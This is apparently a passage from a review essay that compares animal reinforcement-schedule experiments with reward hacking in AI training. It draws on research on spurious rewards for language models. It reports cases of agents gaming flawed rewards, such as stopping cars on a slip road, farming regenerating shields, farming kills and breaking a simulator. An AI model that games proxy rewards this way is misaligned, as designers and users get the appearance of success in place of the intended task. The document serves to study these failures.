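Gharib, Gade and Roberts tested the rule in 2004 with two signals in random order. Trials with one signal always ended with food, and trials with the other did so a quarter of the time. The rats were equally hungry and practised on both kinds of trial, yet their presses varied more in duration when food was less likely. *Variation of bar-press duration* (2006) covers two experiments of this type and a test of a rival explanation, frustration. If frustration were the cause, leaving out the food in a procedure where the first press usually brought it should have made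 presses much longer, but it did not.

### Six colours, six chances of food

In *Effect of Reward Probability on Spatial and Temporal Variation*, Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) tested a much wider range of probabilities. Six pigeons pecked at a coloured circle on a touchscreen. Each peck inside the circle had a one-in-five chance of ending the trial, whatever the colour. The chance of food at the end depended on the colour and was 100, 35.3, 12.5, 4.4, 1.5 or 0.6 percent. Over 66 daily sessions, the birds averaged about 80,000 pecks each.

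As the rule predicts, when food was unlikely, pecks spread out more from left to right and the time between them varied more. Both measures barely changed between 100 and 12.5 percent. Most of the increase came between 12.5 and 4.4 percent, or from food on one trial in eight to food on one in 23. The birds hit the circle no less often on colours that rarely led to food, so they had not simply become careless about the target.

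Three other measures did not fit. Peck duration and the time to the first peck varied no more when food was unlikely than when it was likely. The vertical spread of pecks shrank when food was unlikely. The food tray was below the screen, and when food was certain the birds' pecks drifted down towards it by varying amounts. Stahlman and colleagues argue that these exceptions make evolutionary sense, because a pigeon may find new food by searching in different places but gains nothing by varying how it eats or walks up to a feeder. This is plausible, though they came up with the explanation after seeing the results. A second experiment with the same birds produced the same pattern.

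The change in timing was also modest, since most pecks came about a second apart under every colour. On the poor colours, roughly 2 percent of the gaps were much longer, typically about ten seconds. No one recorded what the bird did during those gaps. It may have been exploring the chamber, which is the sort of variation that could uncover an exploit, or it may have been standing still.

The rule also held in other experiments. Leising, Ruprecht and Stahlman (2014), in *Modulation of Variation by Response-Reward Spatial Proximity*, found that rats varied the duration of their presses slightly more when a sound signalled a 25 percent chance of reward instead of certain reward. They found the same when the lower chance was 10 percent. They also describe earlier work in which pigeons varied their pecks more when the reward was smaller or came later. Rats searching for buried food spread their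 search more widely when a landmark led to food only 20 percent of the time. In another experiment, pigeons pecked less consistently at colours that rarely came before grain, even though pecking had no effect on the grain.

The usual explanation is that varying a successful action risks losing its reward. When there is little reward to lose, the risk is small and a new source of food is worth more. Stahlman, Leising and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "secret cache", a spot far from the target where a peck always brings food. A pigeon that expects little food pecks more widely and so is more likely to hit the spot. In machine learning, the cache would be an exploit if the designer had not intended it.

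An experiment on extinction by Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs (2001) is the closest thing to a real cache. Rats earned food by pressing two levers and a key in sequence, and soon learned to ignore two other keys that never produced food. When the food stopped, they quickly began pressing those two keys again. The sequences most common in training remained the most common, but the rats occasionally tried something very different. If one of the ignored keys had been connected to the food, they would probably have discovered it.

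### Routines under frequent reward

If scarce reward makes behaviour vary, plentiful reward should make it repetitive. In *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons* (1980), the psychologist Barry Schwartz gave 12 pigeons two keys and rewarded them for pecking each key four times, in any order. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. Seventy sequences earned the reward, but each bird settled on a favourite and used it most of the time. When Schwartz then stopped the rewards (extinction), the sequences became much more varied.

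In *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy* (1982), Schwartz reports seven experiments in which 115 students pressed two keys under similar rules. They too developed fixed sequences that the rules did not require. Students told to work out the rule did not fall into a routine, but those who had previously earned rewards for successful sequences were worse at discovering it. When Schwartz made reward depend on variety, students found routines that met the requirement with as little variation as possible.

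If the scarcity view is right, less frequent reward should break up such routines. Schwartz tested this in *Interval And Ratio Reinforcement Of A Complex Sequential Operant In Pigeons* (1982). He rewarded only every fourth correct sequence, or only the first correct sequence after two minutes. Each pigeon still used one sequence more than 80 percent of the time. This may be compatible with the touchscreen result, since one correct sequence in four is a 25 percent chance of reward, and the pigeons at the touchscreen hardly changed until the chance fell below 12.5 percent. Together, the results suggest that a moderate cut in reward is not enough to make a well-practised animal vary what it does.

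### Rewarding variety itself

In *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement* (1982), Schwartz rewarded pigeons for a sequence of pecks only if it differed from the one before, but still required four pecks on each key. No pigeon produced more than a few sequences or earned more than half of the available rewards. He concluded that reward leads to repetition even when repetition means the animal gets less food.

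Page and Neuringer (1985) showed that the requirement of four pecks per key had caused the birds' failures. Only 70 of the 256 possible sequences of eight pecks meet it, so a bird that varied freely would usually get no food. A computer choosing keys at random succeeded on just 29 percent of trials. When they dropped the requirement and asked only that each sequence differ from the previous one, pigeons earned food on more than 90 percent of trials.

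They also tried a much stricter rule, which rewarded a sequence only if it differed from each of the previous 50. The pigeons varied their sequences far more than they did on a control schedule that delivered food at the same rate without requiring variety. Because food was equally scarce on both schedules, scarcity can't account for the difference, which evidently depended on what each schedule rewarded.

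Later work suggests that how much variety a schedule requires matters more than how often it gives rewards. Grunow and Neuringer (2002) rewarded four groups of rats for different levels of variety, then cut the rewards to at most about one a minute and later to about one every five minutes. As food grew scarcer, the rats that needed little variety to get it became slightly more varied, those that needed a lot became slightly less varied, and the groups in between did not change. These shifts were small compared with the differences between the groups.

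Variety also helps animals find difficult solutions, as the scarcity view assumes, but scarcity may not produce it. Neuringer, Deiss and Olson (2000) rewarded rats for a target sequence of up to five presses on two levers. One group also received occasional food for unusual sequences, and only this group learned the five-press target. Another group got food for the target alone, so its rewards were the scarcest. These rats pressed very little on the harder targets, presumably because pressing so rarely produced food. Very scarce reward may therefore make an animal give up before it finds a solution.

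The evidence supports a limited form of the claim. Very low chances of reward increase variation in some parts of behaviour, mainly those the schedule does not constrain, and when reward stops, animals return to options they had abandoned. However, these experiments mostly measured small changes in a familiar act, such as where a peck landed, and did not show animals inventing new ways to get food.

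### Learning more from rarer rewards

Strong recent evidence supports the claim that learners learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone and delivered sugar water just over a second after it began. One group of 19 mice waited about 60 seconds between trials, which allowed 50 trials in a daily session of about an hour. Another 19 waited about 600 seconds and got six trials. A mouse that had learned the connection began licking when it heard the tone.

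The mice with the long wait learned after an average of 8.8 pairings of tone and sugar, and those with the short wait after an average of 94, excluding two that never learned. Three more groups had other waits. Multiplying the wait by the number of pairings gives the approximate training time each group needed.

| Wait between trials | Average pairings needed | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
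| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The training time barely changes as the time between rewards increases from 30 to 600 seconds. On a log-log graph of pairings needed against time between rewards, the four groups in this range lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of −1.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from −1. A slope of −1 means that doubling the interval halves the number of pairings a mouse needs. The 60-second group therefore needed about ten times as many pairings as the 600-second group, so in effect nine out of ten of its pairings added nothing.

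The rule failed for the five mice with a 3,600-second wait, which took 3.6 pairings to learn instead of the 1.3 that the line predicts. They still learned from fewer pairings than any other group, but needed more than twice the training time. The rule had to fail at some point, since no mouse can learn from less than one pairing.

Burke and colleagues also measured dopamine, a brain chemical closely involved in learning about reward. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 3.6 pairings with the 600-second wait and after 36 with the 60-second wait, before the licking did. The rule held for punishment too. When shocks were three times as far apart, mice learned to freeze at a warning tone after a third as many pairings.

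A long wait changes more than the spacing of rewards, and several control groups dealt with the alternatives:

- Some mice had the 60-second wait but only six trials a day, so they drank no more sugar water per session than the 600-second mice. They learned as slowly as other mice with the 60-second wait.
- Others had the same six trials and then stayed in the apparatus for about 55 minutes without sugar. They learned slowly as well, so time spent in the apparatus was not the cause.
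- A third group had the 600-second wait but heard a different tone about once a minute, which never led to sugar. These mice learned after nine pairings, so the frequency of sounds was not the cause either.
- A fourth group had the 600-second wait with two servings of chocolate milk in each gap. They needed 12 pairings. The rule predicts about 27 if all rewards count towards the interval and 8.5 if only sugar water counts, so mice seem to track each kind of reward largely separately.

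In all of these groups, every tone except the distractor led to sugar. To find out whether the spacing of tones or of rewards was responsible, Burke and colleagues kept the 60-second wait and left out half of the rewards. This partial reinforcement doubled the average time between rewards without changing the time between tones. The mice learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number. When only one tone in ten led to sugar, the dopamine response emerged after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed by mice with the 600-second wait. But mice on the 50 percent schedule ended up licking less than half as much as those that always got sugar, and two of the ten never learned to lick at the tone.

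### Why looking back predicts the rule

Temporal-difference learning, the standard account of how dopamine works and a common method in reinforcement learning, does not predict this result. A temporal-difference model keeps an estimate, *V*, of the reward that lies ahead. At each moment it corrects the estimate by a fraction α, the learning rate, of the prediction error δ:

*V* ← *V* + αδ

In the usual versions, the learning rate α does not depend on how far apart the rewards are. A mouse should then learn about the same amount from each pairing whatever the wait, so one that gets a tenth as many pairings in an hour should learn roughly a tenth as much. Burke and colleagues tested a version in which the wait itself can acquire value, so spacing has some effect. Even with its best settings, this version needed more training time as the wait grew.

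Their own model, which they had proposed earlier, works backwards from rewards. Each time sugar arrives, the model updates an estimate of how often a tone comes before sugar, *p*(tone | sugar). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that is useful to the mouse, that of sugar after a tone:

*p*(sugar | tone) = *p*(tone | sugar) × *p*(sugar) / *p*(tone)

The overall rates of sugar and tones, *p*(sugar) and *p*(tone), are updated continuously. The calculation makes sense only if every part of it covers the same stretch of the past, because an estimate from the last hour does not belong with one from the last minute. How far back an estimate reaches depends on how quickly new experience replaces old, which is the size of each update multiplied by the number of updates per minute. If rewards are *I* minutes apart, there are 1/*I* updates of *p*(tone | sugar) per minute. To keep the pace at a constant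 *k*, the size of each update must satisfy

α × (1/*I*) = *k*, and therefore α = *kI*

Ten times the interval gives ten times the learning from each reward, as the mice showed between 30 and 600 seconds.

Burke and colleagues compared three models, and only this one kept the total training time constant over that range. Making the learning rate proportional to the interval brought a temporal-difference model closer to the data, but they object that nothing in the theory justifies the adjustment. The experimental rule is better supported than this explanation of it, since another model might also account for the scaling without an arbitrary adjustment.

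### From a tone to an action

These mice learned that a tone predicts sugar, not that an action earns it, because the sugar came whether or not they licked. The experiments therefore do not show that a rare reward strengthens the preceding action more, which is the effect that matters for exploits.

If the rule did extend to actions, one accidental reward could do more harm on a sparse schedule, though this is an inference that the mouse experiments did not test. An animal fed every ten minutes would learn ten times as much from each meal as one fed every minute, so a meal that happened to follow a useless or unwanted act would strengthen that act ten times as much. If accidents made up the same share of meals, they would also be ten times rarer, and the expected harm per hour would be no greater. But chance would play a larger part, because a single accident could establish a habit long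 before the next meal could correct it.

Skinner's pigeons formed habits more readily when free food came at short intervals, which is evidence against this inference. Even if a pigeon learned more from each reward after a long wait, the next reward would be less likely to follow the same movement, and the extra learning might not make up for that.

The scarcity view predicts that artificial learners will use more exploits where the honest success rate is low. That finding alone would not confirm the view, since a learner that does whatever earns the most reward would also turn to exploits when honest work earns little. Stronger evidence would be that, when rewards are rare, attempts become more varied before any exploit has been rewarded, and an exploit needs fewer rewards to become established. Group-relative updates already have an effect similar to the second result, because a lone success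 is further above its group's average. They have no obvious counterpart to the increase in variety, since a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, whereas a pigeon that expects no food starts pecking somewhere else.

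## The view that learners do whatever the schedule pays for

The payoff view often predicts the same results as the scarcity view, but for a different reason. It holds that the frequency and regularity of rewards matter only because they change how much reward each behaviour earns. If doing the task as intended earns more than an exploit, agents should not adopt the exploit, however rare or irregular the rewards are.

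### Feedback functions

To predict a learner's behaviour from rewards, an observer has to work out how much reward each possible behaviour would bring. Psychologists do this with a feedback function, a curve that plots rewards per minute against responses per minute.

On a variable-ratio schedule that requires 20 responses on average, an animal responding *B* times a minute earns *B*/20 rewards a minute. If it speeds up from 30 to 60 responses a minute, its rewards double from 1.5 to 3 a minute.

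On a variable-interval schedule, the animal waits an average of *T* minutes for a reward to become available. If it responds at random moments, another 1/*B* minutes pass on average before its next response collects the reward. The rate of reward is therefore approximately

*R* = 1 / (*T* + 1/*B*)

With an average interval of one minute, 30 responses per minute earn about 0.97 rewards per minute, and 60 earn about 0.98. Over an hour, the 1,800 extra responses earn about one extra reward, compared with 90 on the ratio schedule.

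Silveira and colleagues compared this formula, which William Baum published in 1981, with three others. They simulated 500 one-hour sessions at each response rate up to 200 a minute, on six schedules with average intervals of 5 to 60 seconds. Baum's formula fitted best on all six. Real animals respond in bursts rather than at random moments, but adding bursts and pauses to the simulation had the same effect as lowering the average response rate.

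Some feedback functions rise and then fall. If a schedule rewards only responses that follow a long enough pause, an animal that responds too fast loses rewards. In a simulation where the required pause varied around an average of eight seconds, rewards peaked at just under 30 responses a minute. Silveira and colleagues also describe a 1967 experiment by Frank Logan in which the required pause was randomly either short or long. The rats tended to respond just after the short pause would have ended and, if no food came, to wait out the long one. This was close to the best possible strategy.

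### What payoffs explain about response patterns

Payoffs explain much of the typical pattern on each of the four basic schedules, but not all of it.

| Schedule | Typical pattern | What payoffs explain | What they leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Fast responding, with a pause after each reward | Speed, because every response brings the next reward closer | The pause, which delays all later rewards |
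| Variable ratio | Very fast responding | Speed, because rewards rise in proportion to responses | Little |
| Fixed interval | Few responses at first, then more and more | The slow start, because early responses earn nothing | Why animals respond many times when one well-timed response would do |
| Variable interval | Steady responding | Steadiness, because a reward may become available at any moment | Why animals respond so often when extra responses earn so little |

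Poor timing might explain the extra responses on fixed-interval schedules, since an animal that can't judge the interval exactly loses less by starting early. The pause on ratio schedules is harder to explain, because a rat maximising its food per hour would start pressing again as soon as it had eaten, however many presses the schedule required. *Effect of quinolinic acid-induced lesions of the subthalamic nucleus on performance* describes rats on a schedule that kept raising the number of presses required, and the length of their pauses depended on that number.

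Animals also rely on signals of when a response will earn something. Ferster and Skinner added a visual "clock" to a fixed-interval schedule, a display that changed as the interval passed. When they ran the clock backward, the pattern of pecking reversed too. Carl Cheney writes in the foreword to their book that nobody can tell from a record of responses which species produced it. Doves and chickens behaved quite differently in the experiments on free food, so species differences apparently matter less when the animal has to earn its food.

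### Ratio and interval schedules at the same rate of reward

Animals respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even when both give the same number of rewards per minute. One explanation is that responding faster brings more rewards on a ratio schedule. Another is that interval schedules are more likely to reward a response after a long pause, which alone could teach an animal to respond slowly.

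Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, separated these explanations using 36 rats. One group of 12 worked on a ratio schedule that rewarded one lever press in 20 on average. Another 12 had a special interval schedule with the same rate of reward, on which a computer set the chance that the next press would bring food at

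*P* = *t* / (*T* × *m*)

Here *T* is the intended average time between rewards, *t* is the total time of the rat's last *m* gaps between presses, and *m* is 50. If the rat pressed faster, each press became less likely to bring food, so it got food at the same rate. One long pause barely changed the average over 50 gaps. The schedule therefore gave the rat almost no advantage for pressing faster or pausing.

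The rats on this schedule pressed about as fast as those on the ratio schedule. In a second phase, the remaining 12 rats worked on an ordinary interval schedule, again with a similar rate of reward, and pressed more slowly than both other groups. Animals on interval schedules therefore seem to slow down because pausing is rewarded. The rats on the special schedule pressed fast even though they gained nothing by it, which a learner guided by the overall feedback function would have no reason to do. In an earlier experiment, rats pulling a chain did respond more slowly on the special schedule than on a ratio schedule, so the question isn't settled. But the newer results favour a version of the payoff view in which learners repeat the actions that have been rewarded, without working out which overall rate of responding would bring the most reward.

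### Pigeons that earned food by switching

One of the clearest cases of animals exploiting a schedule comes from experiments meant to measure preference. The experimenter gives a pigeon two keys, each with its own variable-interval schedule, and counts the pecks on each. Both timers run whichever key the bird is pecking, and a reward that becomes available stays available until the bird collects it. A reward is therefore more likely to be waiting at a key the longer the bird has been away from it.

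Suppose each key's timer averages three minutes and can make food available at any moment. A bird has been pecking the left key once a second for the past 30 seconds. Its next peck on the left has about a 0.6 percent chance of bringing food, because its last peck would have collected anything available a second ago. A peck on the right key, which it has not pecked in that time, has about a 15 percent chance. The bird therefore benefits from switching regularly, and when it does, its pecks show little about which key it prefers. *Concurrent nonindependent fixed‐ratio schedules of alcohol self‐administration* notes that animals switch more when they can make progress on both interval schedules at once.

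In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement*, Herrnstein (1961) trained three pigeons to peck two keys under various pairs of schedules, always with a combined average of one reward every 1.5 minutes. In some conditions he added a changeover delay, so that no peck could bring food for 1.5 seconds after the bird switched keys. Without the delay, two birds that got about 66 percent of their food from one key made only 50 and 56 percent of their pecks on it. With the delay, the birds switched much less, and each key's share of pecks came within about 8 percentage points of its share of food. Herrnstein concluded that food had been reinforcing the switching itself, and that the delay extinguished it.

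The delay changed what an immediate switch could earn but not how often food was scheduled, so a change in scarcity can't explain the drop in switching. This is good evidence for the payoff view. Experimenters still take precautions against this exploit. *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time* describes a three-second delay to stop rats from alternating between levers. *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* instead used a single timer for both options, which removed the incentive to switch.

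### Matching and melioration

The close agreement between shares of pecks and shares of food became known as the matching law. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the rates of responding on two options and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates of reward from them, then

*B*₁ / (*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂)

A more general version, which *The active time model of concurrent choice* sets out, allows for imperfect matching:

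log(*B*₁/*B*₂) = *a* log(*R*₁/*R*₂) + log *b*

The number *a* measures how sensitive the animal is to the difference in reward, and *b* measures any bias towards one option. Perfect matching means both equal 1. If Herrnstein's two birds had no bias, their sensitivities without the delay were about 0 and 0.4.

*Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* explains that matching comes close to the best strategy on two variable-interval schedules, because even the poorer option is worth an occasional visit. But a much simpler rule would also produce matching, so it does not prove that animals maximise their rewards. Herrnstein suggested that the rate of pecking on each key is a constant multiple of the food from that key, which means the bird never has to compare the keys. The constant cancels out when calculating each key's share of the pecks,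 leaving that key's share of the food. Herrnstein admitted that experiments with a single key did not fit this rule well.

Herrnstein and William Vaughan later proposed another process, melioration, in which an animal keeps shifting towards whichever option currently gives more reward per response. It stops when both options give the same reward per response, which is when matching holds. The animal can end up with much less total reward than the maximum available.

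Suppose a pigeon makes 60 pecks a minute, divided between a variable-ratio key that requires 30 pecks on average and a variable-interval key with an average of one minute. If its visits to the interval key are spread out at random, it could earn the following:

| Pecks a minute on the ratio key | Pecks a minute on the interval key | Rewards a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 55 | 5 | 2.67 |
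| 31 | 29 | 2.00 |

Melioration leads to the last row, since both keys then give one reward per 30 pecks. The bird earns no more there than if it had ignored the interval key, and a quarter less than the maximum. When Herrnstein and Gene Heyman gave pigeons pairs of schedules of this kind in 1979, the birds came closer to matching than to maximizing reward. Animals can therefore follow rewards one response at a time and still miss the behaviour that earns the most overall. Similarly, a learner won't necessarily settle on the exploit that earns the most reward. It may settle on a less rewarding exploit, or on doing the task as intended, if every small change from that behaviour earns less.

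### When the reward loses its value

A learner guided by the rewards its actions bring should also stop working for a reward it no longer wants. In 1983, Anthony Dickinson, D. J. Nicholas and Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food on ratio or interval schedules, then gave them an aversion to the food by pairing it with illness. They tested the rats without delivering any food, so that they could not learn anything new about what pressing produced. The aversion made rats trained on the ratio schedule press less, but it had much less effect on those trained on the interval schedule. *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice* (Wiltgen, Sinclair and colleagues, 2012) found the same difference in mice.

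One explanation is that an animal learns what its action produces by noticing that more responses bring more rewards. This connection is obvious on ratio schedules but hard to notice on interval schedules. An animal on an interval schedule then responds out of habit, because the situation triggers the response without the animal expecting food.

Interval training does not always have this effect. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, trained rats on two levers, presented one at a time, that produced different foods. One group had intervals averaging 15 seconds and earned about 1,400 rewards, while the other ended up with intervals averaging 90 seconds and earned about 470. After the researchers made one food aversive, only the long-interval group pressed less for it. In another experiment, the short-interval group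 earned about 470 rewards and the long-interval group about 1,400, and both groups pressed less for the aversive food. The rats therefore pressed out of habit only when their rewards had been both frequent and numerous.

The view that learners do whatever the schedule rewards has to refer to the reward a behaviour earned during training, which may differ from what the behaviour is worth now. For example, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat.

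### Hackable rewards

Machine learning researchers have their own form of the payoff view, which compares two reward functions. The true reward represents what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward the agent actually receives. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair hackable if an agent could switch to a policy that earns more proxy reward but less true reward. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

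*J*_true(π) < *J*_true(π′) and *J*_proxy(π) > *J*_proxy(π′)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, which reflects what the owner wants, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. If the robot cleans just the attic, it earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. If it cleans just the bedroom and kitchen, it earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The first policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the second, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

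Suppose the proxy also rewards cleaning the bedroom. It still omits the kitchen, but no choice of rooms now earns more proxy reward and less true reward than another, so the pair is unhackable. However, this holds only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. Suppose it can, and one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. That policy has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.9. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 of each, so the pair is hackable again.

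Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. A language model chooses its words with some randomness, so it is closer to the case where any policy is allowed.

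The theorem shows only that exploits are possible, because its definition counts any pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach. In the researchers' example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change, but a policy that did so would still count against its reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. In that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

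How hard training pushes for reward also matters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms (2026)* divides a flawed reward into a true part *q* and a spurious part *s*:

*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

In the standard model of training on human preferences, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. With α = 0.5, a good answer with *q* = 1 and *s* = 0 gets a reward of 0.5, while a bad answer with *q* = 0.2 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6. Training then multiplies the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by 1.1 if λ = 1, by 2.7 if λ = 0.1, and by about 148 if λ = 0.02. Depending on λ, the same small difference in reward can have almost no effect or decide the outcome.

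### More capable agents

A learner also has to be capable enough to use an exploit. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using agents much simpler than today's language models. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. Then they trained neural networks of different sizes on each function. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

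In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress. Every network had the same reward function, but only the larger ones learned the behaviour that scored higher.

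Pan and colleagues found similar effects in some cases when they trained agents for longer, let them act more precisely or gave them better information. Agents also exploited the proxy reward in cases where it was positively correlated with the true reward, so a proxy that looks sound in ordinary behaviour can still fail when an agent optimises for it.

The count of five depends on how the researchers defined the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the researchers counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment. The count also leaves out some exploits. Riverraid showed no general decline, but some agents there used a bug to halt their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

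### What a catalogue of exploits can show

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. In several, the exploit clearly earned more than the intended behaviour. Agents playing StarCraft II received reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that regrew. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. In a 2021 competition based on NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters, because the game score rewarded kills and didn't require progress towards the amulet.

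The most informative cases are those where someone then changed the reward. Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing new screens. The agent stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept producing screens that counted as new. When Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, the animations stopped earning reward and the agent left to explore. As with the changeover delay, the exploit disappeared when it was no longer rewarded. However, removing one exploit doesn't always get agents to do the intended task. After the StarCraft researchers fixed the shield problem, their agents found a way to break the simulator.

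A catalogue cannot show how common exploits are, because it doesn't count the training runs in which nothing odd happened. Dharna and colleagues chose cases for being surprising and mostly left out staged tests of bad behaviour. Their selection also favours the view that learners do whatever the schedule rewards, because a researcher is more likely to notice and report a behaviour that earns a remarkable score than a habit that earns nothing. Superstitious behaviour could therefore be common in trained agents and still be missing from the collection.

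The payoff view is also easy to defend after the fact. If an exploit appears, it must have been rewarded, and if it doesn't, perhaps the learner couldn't find it. A fair test would measure how often the learner tries the exploit before training and how much reward each behaviour earns. The experimenter could then change the exploit's reward while keeping the overall frequency of reward the same, as Herrnstein did with switching. The payoff view predicts that this will change the exploit rate. The experimenter could also make all rewards rarer without changing which behaviour earns more. The payoff view predicts that the learner should still settle on the same behaviour, though perhaps more slowly, whereas the scarcity view predicts more exploits.

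## Does random reward create new behaviour or amplify old behaviour?

If a verifier rewards answers at random, every way of answering earns the same average reward, so the payoff view predicts no particular change. The accidental-strengthening view predicts new habits that differ between copies of the model, and the evolved-behaviour view predicts more of what the model already did. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on random reward, which, like the pigeons' free food, doesn't depend on what the learner does.

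### Coin-toss rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, using group-relative updates and changing only the reward rule. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
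| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model gave most often | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random reward improved the model more slowly than the other rules did, but how often it was given made little difference to the final result. The model also improved when the chance of reward was 70, 30 or even 0.1 percent. It did not change when the chance was zero, because every answer then scored the same.

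By contrast, random reward did little for Meta's Llama models or for OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and it made some of them worse. OLMo2 improved clearly only when reward depended on correctness.

The researchers traced much of the difference to the Qwen model's habit of writing a Python program and then writing out what it would print, without being able to run it. Before training, the model did this in 65 percent of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest. Under random reward, the share of answers containing code rose as high as 95.6 percent. The Llama models and the base OLMo2 model hardly ever wrote code. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but was right more often when it didn't.

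Shao and colleagues also induced the code-writing habit directly, by making every answer begin with a sentence saying it would use Python. This raised the Qwen model's score by 15 points without any training and cut one Llama model's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Writing code therefore probably accounts for much of the Qwen model's gain from training, but it doesn't account for all of it, because training also made the model repeat itself less.

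### How clipping could favour common behaviour

A group-relative update makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded answers less likely. If reward is random and most answers are correct, most answers in both groups will be correct, so the pushes up and down cancel on average. This means random reward can't work just because most of the answers it rewards are correct.

Shao and colleagues proposed that a safeguard called clipping upsets this balance. The training program usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. If a word's probability has risen by more than 20 percent since the model wrote the batch, the program ignores further pushes upwards but still applies pushes downwards. The reverse applies if the probability has fallen by more than 20 percent. Outside these limits, random reward therefore tends to move the probability back towards its earlier value.

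The limits affect common and rare words differently. A word with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. It can fall to its lower limit of 0.68, but below that only updates that raise its probability still apply, so the net effect is to make the word more likely. A word with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, both easy to reach, so its probability can't rise much in any one batch. Over many batches, this should shift probability toward whatever the model already tended to write.

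When the researchers turned clipping off, random reward no longer reliably increased code use or accuracy. Among runs that differed only in their random draws, some reached high accuracy and others got worse. This scatter is closer to what accidental strengthening would produce. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the explanation and wrote that the gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

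### Memorised answers and other objections

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, the 2025 paper argues that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal and that random reward also helps some models outside the Qwen family. It proposes instead that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random reward reinforces fewer of them and training does less damage.

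A second objection is that the Qwen model had seen the test. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 3.8 percent. On fresh problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. The original results fit this objection quite well. Random reward added about 10 points on the 2024 AIME, a school competition. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards that ignored the correct answer changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers that appear to switch the network from reasoning to recall.

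The objection matters a great deal for whether the model got better at mathematics. It matters less for the two explanations of superstition, because the model could already recite memorised answers before the rewards began. Both sides of this dispute say the rewards amplified old behaviour, but they disagree about which behaviour. Code can't fully explain the improvement, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found two tasks on which a Llama model improved under such rewards, although it almost never wrote code before or after training.

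### The same rewards given to different learners

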